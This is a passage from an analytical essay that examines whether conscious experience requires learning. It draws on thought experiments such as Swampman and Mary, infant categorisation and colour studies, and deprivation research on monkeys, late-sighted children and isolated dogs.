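But someone can wake with a pain unlike any she has had before. She cannot say what kind it is, and it reminds her of nothing, yet it hurts. A defender of the view that consciousness has to be learned can reply that she still categorises it as a pain, as bad, and as being in her leg. However, "bad, and in my leg" may be a category that nobody has to learn. A newborn who pulls its foot away from a pinprick and cries already treats some stimuli as alike and tells them apart from others, which is all that a perceptual category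 requires.

So the argument depends on using "category" in two ways. In the broad sense, a category is anything a creature treats differently from other things. Perhaps every experience falls under a category of this kind, but brains don't learn all of them. Brains do learn richer groupings, such as cats or Burgundies, but there is no obvious reason why an experience must fall under one of those.

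The same gap appears in an invented case. In *Qualia as physical measurements*, which presents a mathematical model of experience, Resende (2022) imagines a baby, Alice, seeing light for the first time. At first she experiences brightness without colour. She notices colours only after further flashes have changed the connections in her brain enough to give her concepts of red, blue and so on. Resende uses "concept" to mean any physical record that groups experiences together.

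Alice had to learn before she could see red, but she felt something before that, because the first flash was bright. Taken at face value, her story suggests that *particular* experiences require particular concepts, and it counts against the idea that all experience requires learning.

Resende nevertheless draws from it the principle that "Qualia cannot arise except in relation to concepts". Resende also holds that concepts form in response to qualia, which makes it hard to see how either could come first. Resende answers that they arise together, as two sides of one process, which Resende calls "dependent origination", a term from Buddhist philosophy.

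Resende's mathematical version of the principle is weaker than the principle itself. It treats a concept as the set of all qualia that fall under it, and requires that two qualia falling under exactly the same concepts be the same quale. This allows a quale that falls under no concept except the one containing every quale. There can be only one such quale, since a second would count as the same one. A newborn's first experience could be that quale.

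### The first felt moment

If Alice did not feel her first flash even as brightness, it is unclear what would make her feel a later one. In *Is Learning the Cognitive Basis of Consciousness?*, Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2021) raised this kind of objection against Cleeremans and his colleagues. They accepted that learning shapes experience, but argued that there must already be some experience for learning to shape.

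The objection is strongest if learning itself requires experience. Suppose we show Alice a hundred flashes, and her brain can learn only from the ones she feels. She doesn't feel the first, because she hasn't learned anything yet, so she learns nothing from it. Her brain is therefore unchanged when the second arrives, and she doesn't feel that one either. The same is true of all the rest.

Anyone who holds the stronger claim must therefore say that the brain learns from flashes it doesn't feel. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues say this in *Matter that thinks also thinks about itself*. They describe plants, infants and machines as *sensitive*, meaning that they go into different states in different conditions and react accordingly, and sensitivity need not come with feeling. The digit reader shows that a system can learn a good deal this way, since presumably nobody thinks it felt the first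 9 it was shown. The regress ends because, on this view, the early flashes change the brain without being felt, and experience begins once the brain has become sensitive to its own sensitivity.

This explains how the hundredth flash could differ from the first, but not why the difference should come with feeling. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Overgaard (2023), in *Ontogenetic emergence as a criterion for theories of consciousness*, point out that an embryo of a few cells has no brain, and that an adult is conscious. If consciousness depends on the brain, there must be a first moment at which there is something it is like to be that individual. Calling the process gradual doesn't remove that moment, because a gradual process also has a beginning. Like learning theorists, someone who thinks that experience starts when certain connections have grown must explain why those connections make the difference.

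A theory that consciousness is learned should say when enough learning has taken place. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Overgaard note that Cleeremans's theory relies on the ability to understand other minds, which is not fully developed until the age of three or four, so younger children would seem to feel nothing. Cleeremans and colleagues reject this. They believe that infants are conscious and suggest that simpler forms of the ability may begin even before birth, but they do not say when a child has learned enough. If the necessary learning happens in the womb, the theory becomes very hard to test in humans.

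Unfelt learning also doesn't help with the other half of the theory, which is about caring. In 2019 Cleeremans and colleagues wrote that their view makes sense only if agents can learn "which phenomenal states they want to find themselves in". Phenomenal states are felt, and nobody can learn to prefer the feeling of warmth to the feeling of cold before having had at least one of them, so this learning cannot come before all experience. Cleeremans and colleagues could say instead that a creature starts with unfelt pushes towards some states and away from others, much like Edelman's value signals, and that feeling and preferring develop together from these. But then the first thing the creature learns to want is not a phenomenal state.

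### Does the past have to be real?

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell observed that it is logically possible for the world to have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. The adults in such a world would never have learned to see or talk, though their brains would be just as they are now.

If experience required learning that really took place, a woman with a toothache could refute Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. She could reason that she is in pain, that pain requires a past in which she learned, and that the world is therefore more than five minutes old. It seems too easy to refute the hypothesis this way, without any physical evidence. A defender could answer that she cannot be certain she is in pain until she knows something about her history, but few people would accept that they need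 to know their history to be certain they have a toothache.

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This "Swampman" goes home and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson argued that it could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and that it meant nothing by the sounds it made. His point was about thought and language. Lalor (1999) notes in *Intentionality and Qualia* that Davidson allowed that how things feel could stay the same while what a person's thoughts are about changes.

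Fred Dretske went further and denied that such a copy would feel anything. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the thesis of Dretske's 1995 book is that all mental facts are facts about representation, and all facts about representation are facts about "informational functions". A state has an informational function if its job is to indicate something, as a fuel gauge's job is to indicate how much petrol is in the tank. If lightning made a lump of metal that looked just like a fuel gauge, its needle might move, but it would have no job and could not be wrong. Dretske held that evolution gave our senses their jobs. Swampman has no ancestors, so on this view its eyes have no job, its brain represents nothing, and it has no experience.

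Dretske's theory denies experience to Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, because it has no evolutionary history. The theory doesn't require individual learning, so the case doesn't support the claim that a brain has to learn to be conscious. A newborn that has never been exposed to anything still inherits senses with functions, and Dretske's requirement doesn't rule out its experiencing the first flash of light it sees.

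| What experience requires | A newborn that has learned nothing | An accidental copy of an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that really happened | No experience | No experience |
| Structure of the kind that learning leaves | Experience only if genes have built the structure | Experience |
| Senses with functions from evolution (Dretske) | Experience | No experience |

Ned Block, a philosopher who thinks that experience has qualities beyond what it represents, holds that any materialist should accept that physical constitution fixes qualia, so the copy must feel the same as the original when their brains are in identical states. Lalor also rejects Dretske's verdict, but for a different reason. He thinks that qualia depend on how a creature interacts with its surroundings, and he asks why a detector that evolved for green could not become a detector for red as the creature adapts. If functions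 can change within a lifetime, evolution has not fixed them permanently.

Dretske's view also has a problem with when experience begins. If Swampman burns a hand on the stove, shouts and runs it under the tap, the view implies that Swampman feels no pain. If its senses could acquire functions later, through years of use or in its descendants, then burns would start to hurt at some point even though the brain's state during a burn had not changed. A supporter can insist that having a function depends on history, as being a genuine banknote does. That is true of banknotes, but it is harder to believe that whether a burn hurts depends on history.

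Cleeremans's wording puts him in the top row of the table, because Swampman has not learned about its own representations. He also calls an agent designed to look up memories with emotional value attached "mere simulation", and contrasts it with agents whose motivation is "self-developed". Swampman's motivation is not self-developed either. But he also stresses continual learning, and Swampman starts to learn in its first second, so it could feel the burn under a version of the theory that required only ongoing learning.

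### Mary remembers a red she never saw

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. He argued that she learns something new when she leaves and sees colour for the first time, so the physical facts are not all the facts. A forum post, *Mary and the Black And White Memory Implant*, changes the story so that, before Mary ever leaves the room, a machine gives her a perfect memory of having been outside and seen colours, though neither happened.

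The post's author thinks the result depends on whether she believes the memory is real. If she does, seeing colour later will bring nothing new. If she knows it is false, the memory will be one more piece of information, and her first real sight of grass will still be a revelation. One commenter replied that her beliefs don't affect whether she can picture red. Even after hearing that the memory came from a machine, she can still call red to mind, dream about it, and pick out red things when she goes outside.

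The commenter has the better argument. Someone who learns that a holiday memory is false may enjoy it less, but will still remember the sea as blue. If Mary can picture red, she experiences red although no red light has ever reached her eyes. Exposure to red is then not necessary for experiencing it, provided that something else puts the right structure in place. If Alice had been given the same implant before birth, she might have seen her first flash in colour.

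The commenter also suspected that a machine could make a perfect copy only if someone had once had the experience it copied. In that case, someone else would have done the learning. But this is a point about how an engineer would get the data, and lightning could produce the same pattern without any data.

Mary is still a poor guide to a brain that has learned nothing, because she has spent decades seeing edges, faces and shades of grey. A memory of a red tomato relies on much of that experience. The same implant in a brain without it would have to supply the tomato's shape, distance and solidity as well as its colour.

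## How do infants build perceptual categories from examples, and does this change what they perceive?

Babies have had little time to learn, so they are natural subjects for studying how learning changes perception. They cannot describe what they see, but they tend to look longer at new things than at familiar ones. Since the mid-1970s, psychologists have used this tendency to find out which things a baby treats as alike.

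### The familiarisation method

In a typical experiment, a baby sees several examples of one category, such as twelve photographs of cats. The experimenter then shows her two new photographs side by side, one of a cat and one of a dog, and times how long she looks at each. If she looks longer at the dog, the cats she saw earlier have apparently made the new cat familiar too.

The experimenter has to rule out two other explanations. Babies might prefer dogs to cats, or they might be unable to tell one cat from another. In the second case, the new cat would look like a repeat, and the babies would not have grouped anything. Lake credits the psychologists Bomba and Siqueland with adding controls for both in 1983, in a set of university lecture slides titled *Concepts in infancy*.

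Bomba and Siqueland drew a triangle, a square and a diamond in dots, then shifted the dots by varying amounts to make distorted versions of each. Infants aged three to four months saw six distorted triangles, two at a time. They then saw the original triangle beside the original square, both for the first time, and spent 62% of their looking time on the square.

In another version, the test paired the perfect triangle, or "prototype", with one of the distorted triangles the infants had already seen. If infants remembered only the individual pictures, they should have found the prototype more novel and looked at it longer. Immediately after familiarisation they showed no clear preference, spending 47.4% of their looking time on the old triangle. When Bomba and Siqueland tested another 36 infants after a three-minute delay, those infants spent 59.9% of their looking time on the old triangle.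 After the delay, the prototype was apparently more familiar to them than the old triangle, even though they had never seen the prototype before.

Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, showed colour photographs of animals to infants of three and four months. Each infant saw twelve pictures from one category, two at a time, in six 15-second familiarisation trials. Two 10-second tests followed, each pairing a new member of that category with an animal of another kind. One experimenter watched the infant's eyes through a peephole during familiarisation, and a second, who did not know which animals the infant had seen, took over for the tests.

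| Infants saw | Test pair | Looking at the animal from the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | New dog and bird | 61.7% |
| Cats | New cat and bird | 63.6% |
| Cats | New cat and dog | 65.1% |
| Dogs | New dog and cat | 50.2% |
| Less varied dogs (two groups) | New dog and cat | 63.4% and 65.1% |

Infants who had seen no series beforehand did not prefer birds to cats or dogs, or dogs to cats. Infants could also tell two cats or two dogs apart.

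Infants who had seen cats treated a dog as new, but, oddly, infants who had seen dogs did not treat a cat as new. Quinn and colleagues suspected that the dogs were too varied. Mothers' ratings of how typical each animal looked varied more for the dogs, and two new groups of infants who saw more uniform sets of dogs both looked longer at the cat. The evidence for the original asymmetry is modest, with only twelve infants in each group and no statistically reliable difference between their preferences for the new animal (65.1% and 50.2%). The result with uniform dogs matters more, because it suggests that infants' categories depend on which examples they see.

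As Lake points out, these experiments show only that a three-month-old separates dogs from whatever they were compared with in the test, not that she has the category "dog". Younger infants make coarser distinctions. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes an experiment by Quinn and Johnson in which two-month-olds separated mammals from furniture but did not separate cats from rabbits, elephants or dogs.

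### How stored examples could make a category

The dot-pattern result seems to show that infants average the triangles they see and store the average. But Quinn and colleagues note that memories of individual exemplars can produce the same effects, and cite work by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. In Nosofsky's model, a perceiver stores the exemplars themselves and never works out an average. The similarity between a new item and a stored one shrinks with the distance between them:

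similarity = exp(−*c* × distance)

Here exp is the exponential function, and *c* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. An identical item has a similarity of 1. When *c* is 1, an item one step away has a similarity of 0.37, and an item two steps away 0.14. The chance that the perceiver classifies a new animal as a cat is its summed similarity to all stored cats, divided by its summed similarity to all stored animals.

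Suppose animals differ only in snout length. A child has stored examples of cats with snout lengths of 1, 2 and 3 and dogs with snout lengths of 6, 7 and 8, and now meets an animal with a snout length of 4.

| Stored animal | Distance from the new animal | Similarity (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at 1 | 3 | 0.050 |
| Cat at 2 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Cat at 3 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Dog at 6 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Dog at 7 | 3 | 0.050 |
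| Dog at 8 | 4 | 0.018 |

The cats add up to 0.553 and the dogs to 0.203, so the chance of "cat" is 0.553 / 0.756, or about 73%. If the child has seen each dog three times and stored every sighting, the dogs add up to 0.610 and the chance of "cat" falls to about 48%. The new animal and the three cats are the same in both cases, so the drop comes only from the child's history with dogs.

Infants in a looking experiment do not name anything, but summed similarity can also represent how familiar a picture is, and infants look longer at less familiar pictures. This could explain the odd result with dogs. If dogs vary widely, and cats resemble one another and fall within the dogs' range, a new cat will be similar to some dog the infant has already seen, and so about as familiar as a new dog. After a run of cats, most dogs will be unlike anything in memory. Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000), in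 *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, argued that a theory should explain both what information infants use and how they get from the exemplars to a category within one session.

Stored exemplars can also explain the effect of the three-minute delay. In an invented version of the dot experiment, each of the six triangles lies 1 unit from the unseen prototype and 1.4 units from each of the others. With *c* at 1, the prototype's summed similarity is 6 × 0.37, or about 2.2. An old triangle has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.25 to each of the other five, again about 2.2 in total, so infants should have no preference. If the delay blurs the memories, *c* becomes smaller in the model. With *c* at 0.5, the prototype scores about 3.6 and the old triangle about 3.5, so the prototype is slightly more familiar even though the infants never stored it.

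Looking times cannot show whether an infant stores an average of the examples, the examples themselves, or both. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* reports brain-imaging signs of both in adults learning one category of dot patterns.

Whatever infants store, recent examples seem to influence their categories more than earlier ones. Althaus, Gliozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Infant categorization as a dynamic process linked to memory*, showed ten-month-olds the same eight drawings of invented animals in different orders. The animals varied in features such as leg and neck length. The infants then saw an animal with average features beside an extreme one. They preferred the extreme animal only if the last drawing in the series had been close to the average.

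Nosofsky's model assumes that the perceiver can already register distances. A child who could not tell a snout of 2 from a snout of 3 could not store them as different cats. So the model explains how memory turns perceived differences into categories, but not where those differences come from. Whether exposure changes the distances themselves matters more for the learning claim.

### When exposure changes what infants can tell apart

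Exposure can help infants see how a pattern is organised. Quinn and Bhatt (2005) report in *Learning Perceptual Organization in Infancy* that three- to four-month-olds failed to group alternating rows or columns of shapes by form when they saw only squares and diamonds, or only the letters H and I. Infants of the same age who saw several such patterns, including one of Xs and Os, did show signs of grouping. Babies six to seven months old can group Xs and Os without this help, but varied examples were enough to bring out the ability in the younger babies within one session, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on maturation.

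Exposure can also narrow what infants distinguish. Researchers measuring looking times have found that six-month-olds can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as they can human faces. By nine months, infants still recognise which human face is new but no longer do so for monkeys, as Thompson recounts in *The Early Development of Memory* (2005).

Olivier Pascalis and colleagues, who reported this change in 2002, later tested whether exposure could prevent it. Parents regularly showed their babies pictures of monkey faces while the babies were between six and nine months old. At nine months, these babies could still tell apart monkeys they had never seen, while babies who had not been shown the pictures could not.

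Speech perception follows a similar course. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that at six to eight months, babies from English-speaking homes could distinguish two Hindi consonants that both sound like "t" to most English speakers. By ten to twelve months few could, though babies growing up with Hindi still could.

Six-month-olds who had never seen a monkey could tell two monkeys apart, but they may have drawn on half a year of seeing human faces. Experiments that deprive animals of early sensation offer a stricter test of whether such discrimination requires prior experience.

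If Lau and colleagues are right that how a thing looks depends on how easily the perceiver can tell it from other things, two monkey faces look more alike to a baby at nine months than they did at six, and narrowing would change experience. But the face test also involves memory, because the baby sees one face first and only later sees it beside a new one. At nine months she might still see that the two faces differ when they are side by side, but not remember the first well enough to tell which one is new.

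### Colour categories before colour words

The rainbow is a continuous range of wavelengths, but people see it in bands. If people learned these bands only from their language, infants should not see them. Skelton and colleagues (2017) tested this with infants aged four to six months, in an experiment that Block (2023) describes in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Each infant saw the same colour on both sides of a display until it was familiar. A new colour then replaced it on one side, and the experimenters measured how much longer the infant looked at the new colour than the old one.

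Infants looked longer at some new colours but not at others, and this pattern divided the hues into five categories. Block labels them reddish, greenish, bluish, purplish, and one running from orangish brown to yellowish green. Infants could often distinguish two colours within a category when they saw them together, so the categories do not simply reflect which colours infants can tell apart.

Skelton and colleagues compared infants' colour categories with a survey of colour words in many languages, and four of the five infant boundaries matched common boundaries between words. They suggest that four of the categories come from two channels early in the visual system, one contrasting red with green and the other yellow with blue.

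This counts against the idea that people learn all their perceptual categories from culture or language. Infants aged four to six months have already had months of exposure to light that could tune those channels, and experience can add categories later. Block cites evidence that brief training can give adults new colour categories. But if each baby built its colour categories only from the objects it happened to see, the agreement between infants and unrelated languages would be surprising.

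### Infants who beat adults

Past exposure can make people worse at judging what is in front of them. *The Influence of Memory on Visual Perception in Infants, Children, and Adults* (Jaffe-Dax, Potter and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at Princeton with 24 infants aged ten to fourteen months, 24 five-year-olds and 24 young adults. Two colourful pinwheels appeared in turn in different places, one more vivid than the other. Both then vanished and grey squares marked where they had been. Participants received no instructions, but people of all ages tend to look towards vivid colours, so the researchers counted a response as correct if the participant looked first at where the more vivid pinwheel had been.

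Infants were right 69.7% of the time, five-year-olds 72.6% and adults only 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

The adults did worse partly because earlier trials pulled their judgements towards the average, an effect that appeared in all three age groups but was significantly stronger in adults. Suppose the pinwheels so far have had an average saturation of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the most vivid, and the next two are 0.8 and then 0.75. If an adult's memory of the first shifts towards the average, to 0.7, the second will seem more vivid and she will look at the wrong square.

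Adults also completed more trials than infants, and later trials were harder. To test whether this explained the age difference, Jaffe-Dax and colleagues cut the older participants' data to match the infants' number of trials, and the difference remained. It also remained after they replaced five adults who had worked out what the task was about.

The adults may still have seen both pinwheels as accurately as the infants did. The first pinwheel was gone by the time they chose, so past trials could have distorted their memory of it without changing how it had looked. Either way, the infants relied less on past trials and did better, so perceiving a difference in vividness does not seem to require much memory of earlier examples.

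### Do infants need concepts of colours?

One argument that experience must be learned relies on the premise that people experience everything as belonging to some category. If every such category were a concept, something a person can think and reason with, then babies without colour concepts could not experience colours. Block argues that infants aged six to eleven months see colours in categories but do not normally have or use colour concepts.

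Block's evidence that young infants lack colour concepts comes from what surprises them. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) had infants watch an object pass behind a screen just wide enough to hide it and a different object come out. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, but infants did not look longer when a red ball went in and a green ball came out until they were eleven and a half months old. Block concludes that the younger infants see red and green but do not normally notice the change, and so do not apply any concept of colour.

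E. J. Green's *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* challenges both halves of the argument. In the colour experiments that use familiarisation, infants compare a new colour with their memory of an old one, so the categories might belong to memory rather than to seeing. Another result does concern seeing, since four-month-olds move their eyes to a coloured patch faster when its background belongs to a different colour category than when both are shades of the same colour.

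Green thinks a "perceptual magnet" could explain this without any category. The visual system might treat one typical green and one typical blue as especially likely and pull other shades towards them. Suppose the typical green is at 30 and the typical blue at 70 on an invented hue scale, with the boundary at 50, and each shade moves a fifth of the way to the nearer of the two. Shades at 45 and 55 would move to 42 and 58, widening the gap across the boundary from 10 to 16. Shades at 55 and 65 would move to 58 and 66, narrowing the gap within blue from 10 to 8. Infants would then find the patch faster across the boundary, even without a mental representation of blue in general.

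Infants do sometimes react to colour. In *Priming infants to attend to color and pattern information*, Wilcox and Chapa (2004) first showed infants that colour went with function. For example, a red container poured salt while a green one pounded a peg. Infants aged seven and a half months then looked longer when a red ball reappeared green. Block replies that this training may have given them a new, rudimentary concept. Green thinks it simpler to suppose that they already had the concept and the training prompted them to use it.

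Green's best evidence is an experiment without such training. Kaldy and Blaser (2009) first measured which colour differences and which shape differences drew nine-month-olds' eyes equally well. They then hid an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealed either the same object or one with a different colour or shape. Infants looked longer at both kinds of change, and their surprise lasted through more trials for colour than for shape. Infants in earlier studies may have ignored colour changes because those changes were less striking, or because objects often seem to change colour as they pass into shadow.

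This weakens Block's case that infants lack colour concepts, but it doesn't show that they need such concepts to see colours. A nine-month-old who can reason about an object's colour may already have been seeing colours for months. Green also accepts that people can perceive particular shades without having a concept of each, and on the magnet explanation a four-month-old might see shades without representing any colour category. So neither philosopher's position supports the view that a baby must acquire a concept of red before red can look like anything to it.

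### What looking times leave open

When infants familiar with cats look longer at a dog, they have distinguished the two animals and kept some trace of the cats at least until the test. If they don't look longer, the result is harder to interpret. They may not see the difference, may see it but not remember the first picture, or may remember it and find both pictures equally interesting. Newborns complicate this further because they can prefer what is familiar. Thompson describes babies as young as eight hours who learned some faces in less than a minute, and then preferred composites of those faces to composites of unfamiliar ones.

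None of this directly measures experience. Block thinks that when babies grow bored with a colour and perk up at a new one, they probably see the colours consciously, though he calls this "not a knock-down argument". Bored adults usually do consciously experience what bores them. But a month or more before birth, a fetus will also stop kicking at a repeated loud sound and start again when the sound changes. Anyone who takes renewed interest as a sign of experience in babies should accept it as a sign in the fetus too, or explain the difference.

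Forming categories may not require awareness either. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, argues that infants form perceptual categories automatically, through exposure alone, without awareness of the process. Adults can similarly tell at a glance whether a face is male or female without being able to say what information they used. If Mandler is right, an infant's success at grouping pictures is poor evidence that she feels something. It doesn't follow that babies feel nothing, since the adults still see the face.

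The computer model that Althaus and colleagues used represents each drawing as a set of numbers, moves a stored point towards each new drawing, and treats the distance between a drawing and its nearest stored point as looking time. The model correctly predicted that infants' preferences would depend on the last drawing they saw, yet presumably nobody thinks it had any experience of the drawings. A theorist who says that young infants feel nothing can argue that their looking requires no more than such a model does. An opponent can reply that the model reproduces only one measurement of infants, whose brains may do much more than that measurement captures. Timing more looks will not settle their disagreement, though recordings of infants' brain activity might help.

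## What happens when early exposure is missing, or the stimulus is entirely new?

A four-month-old has already had four months of seeing faces, toys and coloured things, so measuring how long she looks at something cannot show what she would see without that experience. Some people and animals come closer to lacking it. Researchers have raised monkeys without ordinary colours and dogs without ordinary bumps and scrapes, and have tested children who could barely see until surgeons removed their cataracts. They have also made adults' eyes send signals to the brain that those eyes had never sent before.

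If the stronger form of the learning claim is true, a creature that lacks the necessary exposure should feel nothing when the stimulus arrives. But failing a test wouldn't by itself show that the creature feels nothing. If a monkey that has never seen colour can't find a red square among grey ones of the same brightness, it may have no experience of the colour, an experience that differs from other monkeys', or the normal experience without knowing what to do with it.

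| What the monkey experiences | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| No colour | Fail, however long it practises |
| A colour, but not the one other monkeys see | Find the square, but group red with different colours from other monkeys, even after practice |
| Ordinary red, which it cannot yet use | Fail at first, then improve quickly |

These signs are only rough guides. Blindsight shows that success at a task doesn't prove experience. Quick improvement is also ambiguous, because practice might change what the monkey sees as well as what it can do.

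### Monkeys under one wavelength at a time

Sugita (2004) kept infant monkeys for nearly a year in a room lit only by monochromatic light, which has a single wavelength. The wavelength changed at random every minute, so over time the light excited all three types of cone, the retinal cells that make colour vision possible. But at any one moment everything in the room reflected the same wavelength, so a leaf differed from a banana only in brightness.

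According to Science News' *Lighting Up the Rainbow*, the monkeys then learned in three days of training to match black, white and grey rectangles, and in three more to match blue, green, yellow and red ones under equal lighting. They still had great difficulty recognising different shades of one colour, or the same colour under brighter or dimmer light. Nine months in a room with sunlight and ordinary lamps did not fix this. When Sugita had them pick the object most like a coloured sample, their choices were also very different from those of normally raised monkeys.

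The monkeys most clearly lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights. Suppose a tomato reflects 80% of long-wavelength light and 20% of middle-wavelength light, and a sheet of white paper reflects 90% of both. In daylight with 100 units of each, the tomato sends 80 and 20 units to the eye, a ratio of 4 to 1. Under a reddish lamp with 200 units of long-wavelength light and 100 of middle, it sends 160 and 20, a ratio of 8 to 1. An animal that relied on this ratio would see the tomato change colour. But the light from the paper also changes, from 90 and 90 units to 180 and 90. Dividing the tomato's figures by the paper's gives 0.89 and 0.22 under both lights, so a brain that compares surfaces can tell that the tomato has not changed.

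A monkey raised under light of a single wavelength cannot practise comparing how much light a surface reflects at different wavelengths. Sugita found that the colour vision of monkeys raised this way depended heavily on wavelength, as expected if they responded to the light reaching the eye and could not correct for the colour of the lighting.

Since the monkeys could match red with red and green with green, the result does not support the idea that they saw no colours. It fits better with a different experience of colour, and so supports the weaker form of the learning claim. The similarity test is the less secure part of the evidence. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, criticise a study that used similarity judgements to compare children's and adults' colour qualia. They doubt that such judgements reveal anything about qualia, and show that noisier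 answers from younger children could explain the apparent differences. Monkeys that guessed more often would also produce an odd map of colours, although Sugita concluded that his monkeys sorted colours differently, not just less reliably.

It is also unclear how far ordinary monkeys organise colours in the same way. *The origin of color categories* reports that monkeys made consistent errors when matching colours, but that unevenness in the set of colours explained those errors without shared categories. The results suggest that monkeys may inherit the order of colours, with orange between red and yellow, but not its division into groups. If so, Sugita's monkeys may have kept the order and lost abilities that normally build on it.

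An earlier experiment points the other way. Brenner, Cornelissen and Nuboer (1990), in *Striking absence of long‐lasting effects of early color deprivation on monkey vision*, studied a macaque that had spent its first three months under far-red light, which made colour vision impossible. Its sensitivity to different wavelengths developed normally. In other studies, animals raised in the dark or in red light could also generally tell wavelengths apart and sort objects by colour later. The results may not conflict, because Brenner's macaque went without colour for only three months and sensitivity to wavelength is a more basic ability than colour constancy. If both are right, a monkey can see colours without early exposure to them but needs that exposure to see colours as stable properties of things.

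### Children who gain sight late

In 2005 the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha launched Project Prakash, which finds and treats children in India with reversible blindness, many of whom have had dense cataracts in both eyes since birth. Their cases bear on a question William Molyneux asked John Locke in the seventeenth century. If a man blind from birth knew a cube and a sphere by touch, and then gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking?

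Researchers with the project tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark and two could locate a bright light, but none could make out shapes. Each patient felt or looked at a simple solid shape from a children's toy set, then tried to pick it out from a pair.

| Sample | Choice | Average correct (guessing gives 50%) |
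|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

So the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. But the patients could match one seen shape with another almost every time, so they were not seeing a blank or a blur. They lacked the connection between how a shape looks and how it feels. When the researchers later retested three of the patients on new shapes, they had improved significantly, one after only five days and without any training. The patients seem to have had an experience at first that they could not yet use. They might instead have improved because what they saw had changed, if they had begun to see the shapes as solid. The researchers think this less likely, because newly sighted people usually take months to learn to pick objects out of a scene.

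*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* reports that Project Prakash patients are susceptible to certain visual illusions immediately after surgery. People used to attribute these illusions to years of seeing rooms and roads, but that doesn't explain why these children experience them.

Colour vision also seems to come easily. MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes evidence that children with mature retinas start out with good colour vision after cataract surgery. Dense cataracts let some light through, so the children had already had some exposure to colour, but they had never seen a clearly coloured object.

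But they may use colour differently. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) tested 10 late-sighted children months or years after surgery. The children recognised markedly fewer objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while children of the same age with normal sight did equally well with both. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that a newborn's poor colour vision is useful because it forces the brain to learn to recognise things by light and dark, a skill that remains when colour vision improves. The late-sighted children missed that stage. An artificial neural network trained on grey images before colour ones handled both kinds well, but networks trained only on colour images, or on colour images first, did worse on grey ones.

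The finding from the children is now in dispute. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, which left them little room to improve. In an invented example, colour lifts one group from 95% to 98% and another from 60% to 79%. The second gain is about six times as large in percentage points, but the odds of a right answer grow roughly two and a half times in both groups (from 19:1 to 49:1 in the first, and from 1.5:1 to about 3.8:1 in the second). Measured by odds, the late-sighted children did not benefit more from colour than the others. In an earlier draft, Wallis and Martin calculated that the data were between 3 and 33 times more likely if the two groups gained equally. They also noted that every child saw the grey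 pictures first, so practice could have helped with the colour ones.

One reviewer was not convinced that odds are the better measure, and Wallis and Martin concede in the final version that the conclusion depends on which measure one prefers. Any reliance on colour may also have a simpler explanation, since late-sighted children usually have blurry vision. In *Color Vision Under Blur*, a 2026 preprint, people with normal sight did equally well with colour and grey scenes when the images were sharp, but did modestly better with colour when the images were very blurred.

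Other differences last. Late-sighted children in Ethiopia were worse than their peers at telling friendly from aggressive scenes, and were still worse when researchers retested them. Vogelsang, Gupta and Vogelsang (2025) found that Project Prakash patients can learn to judge alignment more finely than the sharpness of their sight would suggest, but not as finely as children who have always seen. For touch, early vision may provide a habit. Most sighted people automatically place a touch on the hand in the space they see around them. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* reports experiments that included 19 people born with dense cataracts, who had surgery at ages from two months to 21 years, and found that early sight mattered for doing this automatically but not for being able to do it.

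The patients have visual experience despite these deficits, since they describe, match and are fooled by what they see. But all of them had spent years sensing light and dark, handling objects and listening to people, so their cases test whether experience requires early exposure to clear vision, not whether it requires any exposure at all.

### Dogs that had never been hurt

Pain is a harder test for the learning claim than colour, because it seems to need no interpretation. In *The Effects of Early Experience on the Response to Pain* (1957), Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott compared ten Scottish terriers, raised from puppyhood to maturity in isolation cages that shut out most sights and contact, with twelve littermates raised normally.

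Melzack and Scott chased each dog with a toy car that gave an electric shock on contact. The normal dogs learned to avoid it after an average of about 6 shocks, while the isolated dogs needed about 25. The isolated dogs also pushed their noses into a lighted match more than once and barely reacted to a pinprick. Some stayed close to the person who had just burned or pricked them.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that these dogs did not feel pain because they had not learned to. But the dogs jerked away from the flame, twitched at the pin, and eventually learned to avoid the car. Reflexes can explain the jerks. It is harder to explain why the dogs learned to avoid the shocks if nothing about them was unpleasant, although the kind of unfelt learning Cleeremans relies on might be enough.

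The dogs may have felt pain without knowing what caused it or how to stop it. A puppy that has been nipped, stepped on and scalded has learned that pain comes from particular things and that moving away makes it stop. A dog without that history might feel the burn but not connect it with the match. Dogs raised in isolation are also extremely excitable in new surroundings, and a dog in that state might hardly notice a pinprick, as a soldier may not notice a wound until the fighting is over. Or the dogs may have felt the pain without being bothered by it, like patients who say after morphine that the pain is the same but no longer bothers them. The dogs' behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right.

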